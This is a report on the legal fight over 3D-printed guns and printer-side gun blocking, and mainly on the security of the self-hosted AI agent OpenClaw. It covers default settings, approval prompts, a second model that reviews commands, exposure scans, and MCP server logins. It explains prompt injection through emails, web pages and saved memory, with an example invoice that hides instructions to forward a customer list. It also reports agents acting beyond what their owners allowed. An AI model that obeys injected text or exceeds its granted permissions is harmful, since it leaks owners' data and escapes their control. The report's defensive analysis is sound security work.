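The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the court asked for a response on 24 September. Edwards explains that a single justice can make such a request, so it shows some interest but doesn't mean that the court will take the case. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November, and the court has not yet announced a decision. The petitioners also ask whether the case should have gone back to Texas, where it began, so the justices could take the case without answering the question about code.

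### The Texas ruling on unfinished parts

Defense Distributed also sells physical parts, and in August 2026 it won a separate case about them. The case concerned a 2022 rule by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal gun regulator. The rule treats some kits and unfinished frames as firearms if someone can "readily" complete them. Sellers of these items need a federal licence and must add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers. As TechSpot points out, the rule can also apply to a printed body that still needs work, but not to the file used to print it.

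In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the ATF's rule by seven votes to two. The decision concerned only whether the ATF had the authority to adopt the rule, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The case then returned to Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, who ruled on 17 August 2026 that two of the rule's provisions violated the Constitution.

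O'Connor gave two reasons, which Josh C describes in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*. The first was vagueness. The ATF had listed eight factors for deciding whether someone could "readily" finish a part, including time, expertise, equipment and cost. It had not explained how to weigh them, so a company could not tell when, between a block of metal and a finished gun, its product became a firearm. O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition".

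The second reason was the Second Amendment. Under recent Supreme Court decisions, the government has to show that a modern gun law fits the country's history of regulating firearms. The government pointed to colonial rules for testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those rules mainly prevented accidents, whereas the ATF wanted to make homemade guns traceable. The same distinction applies to printed guns, where a rule can protect the shooter from a broken part or protect other people from the shooter. O'Connor also considered homemade guns a normal part of early American life.

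The ruling is narrow. In *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun*, Schwaar (2026) corrects reports that it made all printed guns legal. The ruling bars federal officials from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. Even for them, it covers only four Defense Distributed products: the M1911 frames, G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. The rule still applies to everyone else, and state gun laws are unaffected. O'Connor also rejected three of the plaintiffs' other claims. Everytown Law expects an appeal, according to Josh C.

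Gun-safety groups see serial numbers and background checks as the minimum a seller should provide, and cities and states have also sued kit sellers. But the federal rule would have limited effect on printed guns, even if higher courts restored it in full, because it depends on a seller to check the buyer and mark the part, and no seller is involved when a person prints a frame at home.

### Printers that refuse to print a gun

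In August 2026, New York was preparing to implement a law that requires 3D printers to block gun parts, and California was considering similar requirements, according to Schwaar. These laws would make a file's hazardous purpose something like a configuration problem, because the file would still be dangerous but the printer would not print it.

To print an object, the owner opens a model of its shape in a program called a slicer, which cuts the model into thin layers and writes a list of movements for the printer. The printer's firmware carries out these movements in order. A check for gun parts could run in the slicer, in the printer or on a company's server.

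The simplest check compares each file with a list of known gun files. It would rarely block a harmless object, but it would miss a file that differs even slightly from the listed version. A check that compares shapes could also catch altered versions. But many gun parts on their own resemble ordinary tubes, brackets and handles, so a check loose enough to recognise variations would also block some plumbing parts and toys. Manufacturers could train a program on examples of gun parts and harmless objects, but the same trade-off would apply.

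If few prints are gun parts, a check for gun parts that rarely makes mistakes can still block many people's harmless prints. If owners print a million objects, including 100 gun parts, and the check catches 95% of gun parts but wrongly blocks one harmless object in 1,000, it will block 95 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects.

| Gun parts per million prints | Gun parts blocked | Harmless objects blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
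|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | About 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | About 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | About 990 | 9% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true share of gun parts. If it is low, most people who see the message will have done nothing wrong and will want a quick way to override it. Someone who wants a gun could use the same override.

The software would also have to apply a legal definition. Schwaar notes that manufacturers may have to program distinctions that courts are still debating. O'Connor's ruling doesn't directly affect the New York law, but a challenger could question how a printer could recognise an unfinished gun part when the ATF couldn't define one clearly. A challenger could also argue that the Second Amendment prevents states from blocking home manufacture. Because New Jersey allows licensed manufacturers to print guns, the software there would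 need to identify the printer's owner as well as the object.

Open-source firmware would be particularly hard to make compliant. Marlin reads the slicer's instructions a few at a time and never holds the whole shape in memory. A manufacturer could add a second computer or require approval from an online service, but the owner could then install an ordinary copy of Marlin without the approval step. Someone who builds a printer from parts would never have the check at all.

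A blocker in a printer's firmware could stop people who never change that firmware, but people who want to print guns have a strong reason to change it.

To make the check hard to remove, manufacturers would have to lock their printers to approved firmware. Marlin's licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, generally prohibits this. A company that sells a consumer product containing software under this licence must usually give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version. To lock their printers, manufacturers would probably have to stop using Marlin and write or buy closed firmware.

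The lock would also prevent useful repairs. When manufacturers sold printers without overheating protection, some owners could add it by replacing the firmware. On a locked printer, they would have had to wait for the manufacturer.

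## Self-hosted AI agents: what OpenClaw leaves to its operator

Settings can remove much of the danger of an AI agent, but not of a gun file, because an agent has no single purpose. A *self-hosted* agent runs on the operator's own computer or rented server. The best-known one, OpenClaw, began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger in November 2025 and spread rapidly in January 2026. By late August, about 388,000 people had starred, or bookmarked, its code, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A non-profit foundation now runs the project, and Microsoft has built a product on it.

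### How the agent carries out a request

OpenClaw's central program, the *gateway*, runs continuously on the operator's machine. It connects to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and stores the credentials for them. It also connects to a language model, which may run on the same machine or on a company's servers. The operator can pair a phone or a second computer with the gateway so that the agent can act there too.

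Suppose the owner of a small shop asks the agent, over Telegram, whether a supplier's invoice has arrived.

1. The gateway checks whether this sender may use the agent.
2. It passes the message to the model with the earlier conversation and a list of available *tools*, such as searching the web, reading files or running commands.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, perhaps a command that searches the owner's mail.
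4. The gateway checks its rules for that tool and, if they allow the request, runs the command with the owner's credentials.
5. The gateway gives the result to the model, which can request another tool or write an answer.
6. The gateway sends the answer to Telegram.

The operator's settings mostly take effect in steps 1 and 4. In step 5, the model may read text that a stranger wrote, such as the invoice.

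### One operator per gateway

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* puts one trust boundary around each gateway. A single operator can use the gateway, or a team whose members trust each other. The developers don't support sharing a gateway among people who might attack each other, and tell such users to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

Anyone allowed to message an agent can use most of its tools. If the shop owner lets a part-time assistant ask the agent about deliveries, the assistant can also ask it to open the payroll file, unless the owner has restricted the agent's tools. The gateway reserves only a few tools for the owner, including the one for scheduling jobs.

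All the agents on a gateway are also inside the same boundary. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search every other agent's conversations there. Someone who keeps one agent for family and another for business might not expect this. The operator can restrict this access with a setting, but the developers don't consider the default a security flaw.

OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who can edit the gateway's settings files as a trusted operator. ArduPilot's developers trust the ground station in much the same way, but they don't go as far. OpenClaw's approach is reasonable for a personal laptop, where someone who can edit those files could do plenty of damage without OpenClaw. It is riskier on a server that several people manage.

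### Strict about access, permissive about actions

The defaults described in OpenClaw's documentation from September to November 2026 make it hard for strangers to reach the agent but put few limits on what it can do.

| Setting | Default | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Only programs on the same machine can connect | Container images accept outside connections |
| Direct messages from strangers | The agent ignores them until the operator approves the sender | A few workplace chat services trust every member |
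| Group chats | The agent answers only in approved groups, usually when someone mentions it | Details vary by chat service |
| Commands | The agent runs them without asking | The operator can set stricter rules for each machine |
| Sandbox | Off | When on, it confines the tools but not the gateway |

On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a pairing code, and the operator approves the sender by entering it. The code expires after an hour. Each service can have only three pending requests, so strangers can't flood the operator.

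A *sandbox* is a restricted environment, by default a Docker container, that limits which files and programs the agent's tools can reach. OpenClaw calls it "not a perfect security boundary" but recommends it for limiting damage. *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw's manual for command permissions, gives the default setting for commands on the operator's own machine as "full", with prompts off, which makes running without a sandbox riskier.

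OpenClaw's security overview describes the defaults as conservative and says, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". That description fits the first three rows. MongoDB, by comparison, didn't make local-only access the default everywhere until version 3.6, and it still doesn't require a login. The last two rows are not conservative by ordinary standards, since a program that can run any command can delete the owner's files or send them to somebody else.

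Containers are an exception for the same practical reason as with MongoDB, and the developers tell operators to require a login when they use the open address.

### The project's own hardened baseline

In July 2026, OpenClaw's security guide included a much stricter configuration that operators could copy, under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". Most of its changes concerned what the agent could do.

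| Setting | Product default | Hardened baseline | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Same machine only | The same | Nothing |
| Strangers' direct messages | Approval needed | The same | Nothing |
| Conversation history | All direct messages share one conversation | Each sender has a separate one on each chat service | A chat begun on WhatsApp doesn't continue on Telegram |
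| Commands | Run without prompts | Blocked | The agent can't run scripts or control other programs |
| Files | The agent can read and change them | Blocked | The agent can't find or edit documents |
| Automation tools | Available | Blocked | The agent can't schedule its own jobs |
| Other agents | The agent can message them and start helpers | Blocked | The agent can't divide up a large task |
| Sandbox | Off | Not set, so still off | Nothing |

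(Operators who use OpenClaw's local command-line installer already get separate conversations.) The baseline also sets a long random token as the gateway's login and disables a mode that lets commands run outside the sandbox.

An operator who copies this configuration gets an assistant that can chat but lacks much of what people install OpenClaw for. The announcement of version 2.0 describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and messages the parent about homework. A parent who started from this configuration would probably have to turn some tools back on for that to work. The developers intend this, and advise operators to restore tools selectively for agents they trust.

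The baseline does not turn on the sandbox. This matters only once the operator starts re-enabling blocked tools, because a sandbox has little to contain while commands and file tools are blocked. To restore commands, the operator has to remove them from a list of blocked tools and change the command policy. The baseline would then ask for approval before every command, which is much safer than the product default, but each approved command would run directly on the operator's machine. If the baseline also turned on the sandbox, commands would run inside it from the start.

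### Why commands run without prompts

In early April 2026, after it had become popular, OpenClaw began running commands without prompting the user by default. The release notes, *openclaw 2026.4.2*, call this "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". They list it as an ordinary change rather than a breaking one, presumably because it didn't interrupt anyone's work. MongoDB, Redis and Jupyter, by contrast, had all made their defaults safer.

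The developers call the default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They argue that if only the owner gives instructions, asking the owner to approve each step adds little, and that an approval prompt can't separate hostile users from each other. OpenClaw's approval system also can't fully predict what a command will do. For example, it can check that a script hasn't changed since the owner approved it, but it can't check everything the script might load. The developers therefore regard approval prompts as a guard against accidents and recommend sandboxes or separate machines for strong protection.

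Prompts also take time. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent runs 60 commands a day and the owner takes ten seconds to answer a prompt for each one. That adds up to ten minutes a day, and after a few weeks the owner may approve everything without reading it. If a list of permitted commands covers nine in ten, the owner sees six prompts a day and spends one minute on them. Such a list offers a middle option between constant prompts and none.

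Critics reject the premise that all the instructions come from the owner. The security company Palo Alto Networks criticized OpenClaw's "near-absent governance protocols" in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. An owner may ask for a summary of an email, and text in the email may then cause the agent to run a command. If approval prompts are off, nobody sees the command before it runs. Even if a prompt can't stop a hostile user, it may let an honest owner notice that a request for a summary has led to a command that uploads files.

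The developers accepted part of this criticism. In late May, OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* described the prompt-free mode as "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduced an opt-in alternative called auto mode. Auto mode runs any command on the permitted list. A second language model reviews all other commands and can allow one to run once if the risk is low. The reviewer passes anything uncertain to the owner, and if the owner can't be reached, the gateway normally refuses the command.

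The reviewing model receives the command and details such as the folder it would run in, but not the email or web page that may have misled the first model. An attacker could still try to influence the reviewer through the text of the command. The reviewer's instructions are to treat that text as untrusted, and OpenClaw refers the decision to a human if the command contains instructions for the reviewer. The reviewer also doesn't receive the owner's request, so it may approve a harmless-looking command unrelated to it. Auto mode is therefore weaker than review by a careful person but probably much better than no review. By November, according to the manual, the reviewer could also approve medium-risk commands.

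The announcement said the developers might make auto mode the default for more users but were "not changing the default today", and the November manual still lists prompt-free commands as the default. An expert with a well-isolated machine could return to YOLO mode with one short command, so a safer default would inconvenience experts little. Beginners are less likely to know they should switch out of YOLO mode. The developers can reply that reviews cost money, delay the agent and sometimes block harmless work, but they haven't published figures on how often this happens.

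Steinberger has also objected to how researchers portray OpenClaw's risks. For the February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger complained on the project's blog that they had disabled the guardrails, allowed broad command access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". According to his post, the researchers later acknowledged disabling the guardrails. But broad command access and no sandbox were OpenClaw's defaults by the time he published the post. His stronger objection is that OpenClaw isn't designed for agents that strangers can instruct.

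### When outside traffic looks local

Programs often trust connections from their own machine because only someone already on that machine should be able to make them. This assumption can fail when the operator adds a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives connections from the internet and passes them to another program. People use proxies for ordinary reasons, such as adding encryption.

If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor's connection reaches the gateway from a local address. A gateway that automatically trusts local connections will then trust anyone on the internet who connects through the proxy. This can happen even if the operator never changed the address setting, in which case a check of that setting would still show the safe default.

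OpenClaw's developers addressed this by having the gateway check requests for the information that proxies normally attach. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, the operator lists the proxies to trust. If the gateway receives proxy information from any other address, it does not treat the connection as local, and it rejects the connection if the login is off. For a trusted proxy, it uses the information to find the visitor's real address.

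The operator still has to configure the proxy to replace any address information that visitors supply, because otherwise a visitor could forge it. The check also depends on the proxy identifying itself. If a program forwards traffic without doing so, the gateway may be unable to recognise that the traffic comes from outside. A login protects the gateway in both cases, so it is a better safeguard than checking where a connection comes from.

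A separate bug, patched in late January 2026, could make a local-only gateway reachable even without a proxy. A malicious web page could steal the gateway's token from a visitor's browser and use it to disable safety controls and run commands. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that this worked on local-only copies because the connection started from the user's own browser. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but the university knew of no confirmed widespread use.

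### What the audit command repairs

The command `openclaw security audit` inspects an OpenClaw installation's settings. It checks whether strangers can message the agent, and looks for gateways open to the network without a login, files that other users can read, and plugins the operator hasn't explicitly approved. An optional deeper check also tries to connect to the running gateway.

The audit can also find protections that don't work, even though someone reading the settings file could easily think they do. For example, an operator may have written detailed sandbox settings but left the sandbox off, much as a drone pilot can turn on a geofence without drawing its boundary. An operator may also try to ban a dangerous command by adding some of its text to a list that matches only the exact names of OpenClaw's own commands.

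Adding `--fix` makes the audit repair some problems automatically. The developers describe this option as intentionally narrow:

| The automatic repair changes | The operator must still change |
|---|---|
| Groups open to everyone, which it restricts to an approved list | The network address and the login |
| Log settings that reveal sensitive details | Whether commands need approval |
| File permissions that are too loose | Whether the sandbox is on |
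| | Which plugins and tools the agent can use |

The repair does not change the most consequential settings. This caution is reasonable because closing a network address could cut off an operator who manages the gateway remotely, and blocking commands could stop every job the agent does. But an operator who sees the repair finish may think the installation is now safe.

The audit also starts from the project's defaults. It flags commands that run without a prompt with a broad warning, which the documentation says is "not proof of a bug". It lists agents' access to each other's conversations only as information, unless it finds signs that people who don't trust each other share the gateway. An operator who disagrees with the trust model will therefore find the audit too lenient.

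### Reports that the project closes

OpenClaw's developers publish a list of security reports that they normally close without action. The list includes:

- attacks in which text persuades the model to misbehave but doesn't get past a login, a sandbox or another rule
- attacks by one user of a shared gateway on another
- complaints about documented defaults, such as agents being able to read each other's conversations
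- missing web protections on a gateway that accepts only local connections

The list saves the maintainers a lot of work. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project recorded 1,309 security reports, about 12 a day. The developers published 535 of them as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they closed 95. Steinberger mocked reports that amounted to "the agent runs commands", which is the product's intended function.

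Volunteers need some way to reject reports like that. But the number of invalid reports depends partly on what the developers chose to count as a vulnerability. A report that a stranger's email can make the agent run a command may be accurate, and the developers could still close it because the attack broke none of the project's rules. We therefore can't tell from the 57% of reports they closed what share described a real danger. They published 535 reports, nearly five a day, so the software had many flaws even by the project's own definition.

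### Version 2.0 and the Trail of Bits review

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, was the project's largest update, with contributions from 933 people. The developers mainly wanted to make OpenClaw easier to install. They removed some configuration and moved much of the rest out of the initial setup, so people could start talking to the agent sooner. New users now make fewer decisions before the agent starts work, so the defaults matter more.

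OpenClaw's installer now stops if the operator tries to put the software on a network without a login, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. RavenDB has a similar check, but MongoDB has left this gap open for years. Operators can still choose OpenClaw's network settings, but they can't accidentally combine network access with no login during setup.

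The update also narrowed several permissions. When an owner chooses to always allow a command, the permission now covers only that exact command in that folder. Owners have to renew most older permissions of this kind. Each conversation can have its own access level, from read-only to full, but existing conversations keep their old permissions unless someone changes them. Amazon likewise kept the old settings for existing storage areas when it changed the default for S3.

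OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the security notes for version 2.0, describes the risks that remain. The agent still runs commands directly on the machine by default. A new store for passwords and other secrets can keep them out of the text the model sees, but it doesn't encrypt them on disk. New controls for sharing conversations help colleagues work together but don't protect them from a hostile colleague. TechSpot also noted that the sandbox was still off by default.

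In September, the project announced the results of a security review by the company Trail of Bits. The review was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-backed programme that pairs security engineers and advanced AI models with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that the company's engineers found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the programme's first week. OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, though the reviewers work for a separate company.

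The review confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's announcement, describes several recurring causes:

- An agent's restrictions sometimes failed to carry over when a request passed through several steps.
- The software used more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule that applied to one name could miss another.
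- The gateway sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one.
- Long-running jobs could keep using access that the operator had since withdrawn.

These flaws undermined restrictions that operators had deliberately set, so an operator who had limited an agent correctly might still have lacked that protection. According to ClawBeat, the developers fixed all the actionable problems in version 2.0 and in a parallel release for users who want fewer changes. The fixes made careful configuration more worthwhile, but they did nothing for operators who had set no restrictions, because their agents could already run commands without asking.

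### When the text itself is the attacker

Attackers can sometimes gain access to other customers' orders in a database by typing text into an order form that the program treats as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same conversation, and it may follow instructions in the email. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

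An attacker can put hostile text in a web page, email, attachment or log file that the owner asks the agent to read. The agent fetches the text itself, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the gateway or pass the sender check, and even perfect network settings aren't enough. The developers write that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", not clever exploits.

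Suppose a fake supplier sends the shop an invoice with hidden instructions to forward the customer list, and the owner asks the agent to process the day's mail.

| Protection | Does it keep the instructions from the model? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only address | No | Keep strangers from connecting to the gateway |
| Sender approval | No, because the owner made the request | Keep strangers from messaging the agent directly |
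| Command prompts | No | Give the owner a chance to notice an unexpected command |
| Sandbox | No | Keep the agent away from files outside the sandbox |
| Blocked tools | No | Prevent the actions that need those tools |

Even the sandbox wouldn't protect the customer list if the agent needed it for its work and could also send email. By default, an agent with messaging tools can message other conversations and chat services, although the operator can restrict this.

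OpenClaw's developers tell operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then what it can do, and to assume that someone may manipulate the model. Version 2.0 labels text from web searches, browsers and plugins as untrusted before passing it to the model. The software also removes certain markers that could make outside text look like a system instruction. Hostile material can still influence the model, according to the release notes.

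The security guide also advises operators to use the newest and strongest models for agents with tools, because smaller and cheaper ones are easier to mislead. Following this advice costs more, unlike setting a database password. An operator who runs a small model at home for privacy may share less data with AI companies but be more vulnerable to a hostile email.

Other companies' tools don't eliminate prompt injection either. SecureClaw, an open-source add-on, runs 55 checks on an OpenClaw installation and teaches the agent to recognise attacks. Its developer, Polyakov, told SecurityWeek that prompt injection is "an unsolved problem across the entire AI industry" and that the tool only makes such attacks harder.

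An agent's memory can also delay the damage. Palo Alto Networks describes how an attacker could spread instructions across several pieces of text that look harmless on their own. The agent saves the pieces, and the instructions take effect only when it later combines them. An owner who approves a strange command weeks later may not know that it began with an email.

One of the project's more promising suggestions is to divide the work between two agents. A *reader agent* with no dangerous tools summarises outside text, and the main agent sees only the summary. The reader can't run a command even if an email misleads it, but its summary might still pass on a false claim or an instruction. This setup also takes more effort, and the main agent may lack details it needs, such as the exact wording of a contract.

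## Exposure and harm among self-hosted agents and tool servers

An internet scan can find an OpenClaw gateway that accepts requests from strangers, but it can't show whether the agent behind it runs in a sandbox or needs approval before running commands. The published counts therefore mostly cover OpenClaw's network settings, which are strict by default, and provide little information about its permissive defaults for sandboxing and command approval.

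### How many copies of OpenClaw are exposed

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that the number of OpenClaw copies reachable from the internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 by 31 January 2026, during the program's first week of fame. Later figures range from about 30,000 to more than 600,000. Some of the variation is due to growth, but much of it comes from differences in how copies were counted.

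Censys searched for control pages whose titles contained one of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. The project had changed its name to OpenClaw only days before, so the search would have missed any copy whose page already had the new name. It also couldn't find gateways whose operators connected through a tunnel, which gives remote access without exposing the gateway itself to the internet.

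In one early count, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed copies of OpenClaw on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting addresses instead of copies would have given a total 29% lower. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 copies seen between 27 January and 8 February. A two-week total like this can include copies that were online for only a few hours.

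The count on SecurityScorecard's live dashboard soon rose much higher. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, noted on 12 February that the total had jumped sharply from counts reported the same day. Penligent cites a later reading of more than 220,000. People probably didn't install the program that fast. The dashboard may have been processing a backlog or adding new addresses without removing old ones.

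During an interview at a conference in March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a single search for OpenClaw on Censys and told VentureBeat that the result was "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. On 31 March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used the same search engine but counted only servers that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and checked within the previous day or so, and found 63,070. Maor's total may have included outdated entries, several entries for one server, or decoys.

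Other estimates are just as uncertain. The security company Cyera gave a range of 65,000 to 180,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*. The highest figure, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, an undated description of a public list that also promotes a company's agent hosting.

Censys' newest count, from July 2026, found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios story. Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026) is consistent with that figure. It reports that Censys found 113,926 servers running the automation program n8n, more than twice as many as for OpenClaw, which ranked second. Censys' total for all AI-related software rose from 164,088 servers in October 2025 to 267,915 in July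 2026. OpenClaw did not exist in October, so it could account for about half of that increase.

It is unclear whether exposure has fallen since the spring. CyberDesserts reports a 53% drop between February and the end of March and credits patches and safer settings, but it compares SecurityScorecard's total of 135,000 with Censys' 63,070. Two searches of Censys in the same month differed by a factor of about eight, so a difference between two companies' totals is very weak evidence of a drop. The fall from 63,070 in March to about 54,000 in July could also reflect a change in search terms.

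Nobody seems to have published a series of counts from before and after a change to OpenClaw's network defaults, as happened with MongoDB. The July count came before version 2.0, whose installer will not put the program on a network without a login. The project switched to running commands without prompts in April, between two Censys counts, but that change affects what an intruder could do, not whether a scan finds the gateway.

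### Reachable, open, outdated or exploitable

Most of the exposed copies Censys found in January still required a token, although news reports often treat every exposed copy as open. But in March, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of control panels were leaking complete settings files, including keys and tokens, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026).

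HEAL Security reports that 78% of the copies in SecurityScorecard's data were outdated versions from before the project's final change of name, although a release on 29 January had fixed three serious flaws. Their operators had had only a week or two to update. Keeping up later took a lot of work. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day.

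An old version is dangerous only if an attacker can reach and use its flaws. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could remotely take over 12,812 of the copies it found, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

| Question | Early 2026 figures for OpenClaw | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger reach it? | 21,639 copies on 31 January | Whether the stranger can log in |
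| Can a stranger get in without a login? | A minority of those copies | How many, and what their agents could do |
| Is it outdated? | 78% of copies in a separate count | Whether anyone can exploit the old flaws |
| Could an attacker take it over? | 12,812 copies in that count | Whether anyone did |

SecurityScorecard also linked 549 copies of OpenClaw to earlier breaches. The link doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them, especially as few people had used the program for more than two weeks.

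There is some evidence that attackers are looking for agents. On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing the port that OpenClaw normally uses and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, though other programs also use this port. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes requests for OpenClaw and other AI tools that began reaching a network of sensors on 10 March, all seemingly from one address.

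### Servers that give agents their tools

Agents often connect to other programs through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as searching a customer database, which an AI application can list and use. A local server runs on the user's own machine. A remote server accepts connections over a network, so, like a database, it needs a login to keep out unauthorized users.

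*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of 414 MCP servers tested on the internet in July 2026, or 91.8%, did not use OAuth, a system that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Such servers can still require a fixed token or key, although Padilla sometimes calls them unauthenticated. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let strangers use their tools without any credential. Some of the others were hardly safer, because their tokens were empty or easy to guess.

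*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,973 live servers. About 41% required no login, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. By Padilla's measure, 70% would have failed. Padilla's own figure is higher, possibly in part because that sample left out servers that rejected every test request, which were probably better protected.

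In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) read source code instead of contacting servers. The public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of them. Kraishan used a scanner to find lines that open a server to every network address, disable the login or accept requests from any website. The scan flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Kraishan then checked 42 of the flagged results by hand and confirmed 30, which lowers the estimate to 6.8%.

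| Study | What the percentage is a share of | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 servers tested over the internet | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 464 servers found in one scan | Tools usable without any credential | 23% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No login of any kind | 41% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 published servers | An open setting in the code | 6.8% after correction |

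Kraishan's 6.8% is a share of published programs, not of running servers. Many of these programs are meant to run locally, and some may have no users. But if thousands of people install one program with an open setting, it counts once in Kraishan's figure and thousands of times in an internet scan.

Padilla and Kraishan both blame defaults and templates. MCP's designers first planned for local servers, where the operating system blocks outside access, and the original specification didn't require a login for remote ones. According to Padilla, the usual command for creating a new server still produces one without a login. Kraishan repeatedly found the same few open settings and describes them as the easiest option in current templates and frameworks.

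This explanation is plausible, since developers copy templates much as repackagers copy settings files. But neither study compared servers built from different templates, and a developer may have deliberately added a line that disables the login. Both researchers recommend requiring developers to take an explicit step to turn authentication off. If one popular framework adopted this requirement, researchers could compare servers built before and after the change.

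Many open servers hold nothing valuable. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of those without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. Many are also short-lived. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. But the more dangerous ones tended to last longer, and only nine of the 41 that Padilla rated critical had disappeared.

### Ollama and its web interface

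In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr found more than 5,200 exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models at home. Of these, 1,652 (about 32%) required no login, compared with the 80% that Hou and colleagues found in 2025. The two studies may have used different lists of servers, so the difference doesn't show that Ollama's users have become more careful.

In both studies, an exposed copy of Ollama was roughly 160 times as likely to be open as an exposed copy of its companion, Open WebUI. Marr found only 24 open copies of Open WebUI among more than 12,000.

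### What OpenClaw's users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) covers problems that a scan can't detect. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw, written between January and July 2026, and 358 reports tagged as security issues on the project's site. Two language models selected 1,218 of the posts. Human reviewers kept 162 of these, along with 180 of the tagged reports. To check for missed posts, the researchers read 200 that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study.

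They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could describe several, and the total came to 521.

| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35% | The agent acts beyond what its owner allowed |
| Exposure | 96 | 18% | Private chats or files appear where they shouldn't |
| Injection | 87 | 17% | A hostile email or web page steers the agent |
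| Execution | 61 | 12% | An add-on runs harmful code |
| Secrets | 35 | 7% | Passwords sit in plain text files |
| Network | 22 | 4% | The gateway listens on a public address |
| Resources | 18 | 3% | The agent repeats a failing task and runs up a bill |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3% | The owner has no record of what the agent did |

The shares reflect what people report rather than how often they suffer losses. Publicity about a problem can also raise the count. For example, one post in the exposure category repeats a claim that more than 900 gateways were leaking keys and chats. The network category is misleadingly small because the researchers classified some exposed gateways as access problems.

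The replies on Reddit contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common was to limit what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%). Only 10% concerned network exposure. Much of this advice amounts to reversing permissive defaults that internet scans can't detect, but the study doesn't show how many readers followed it.

### Incidents and the settings that might have prevented them

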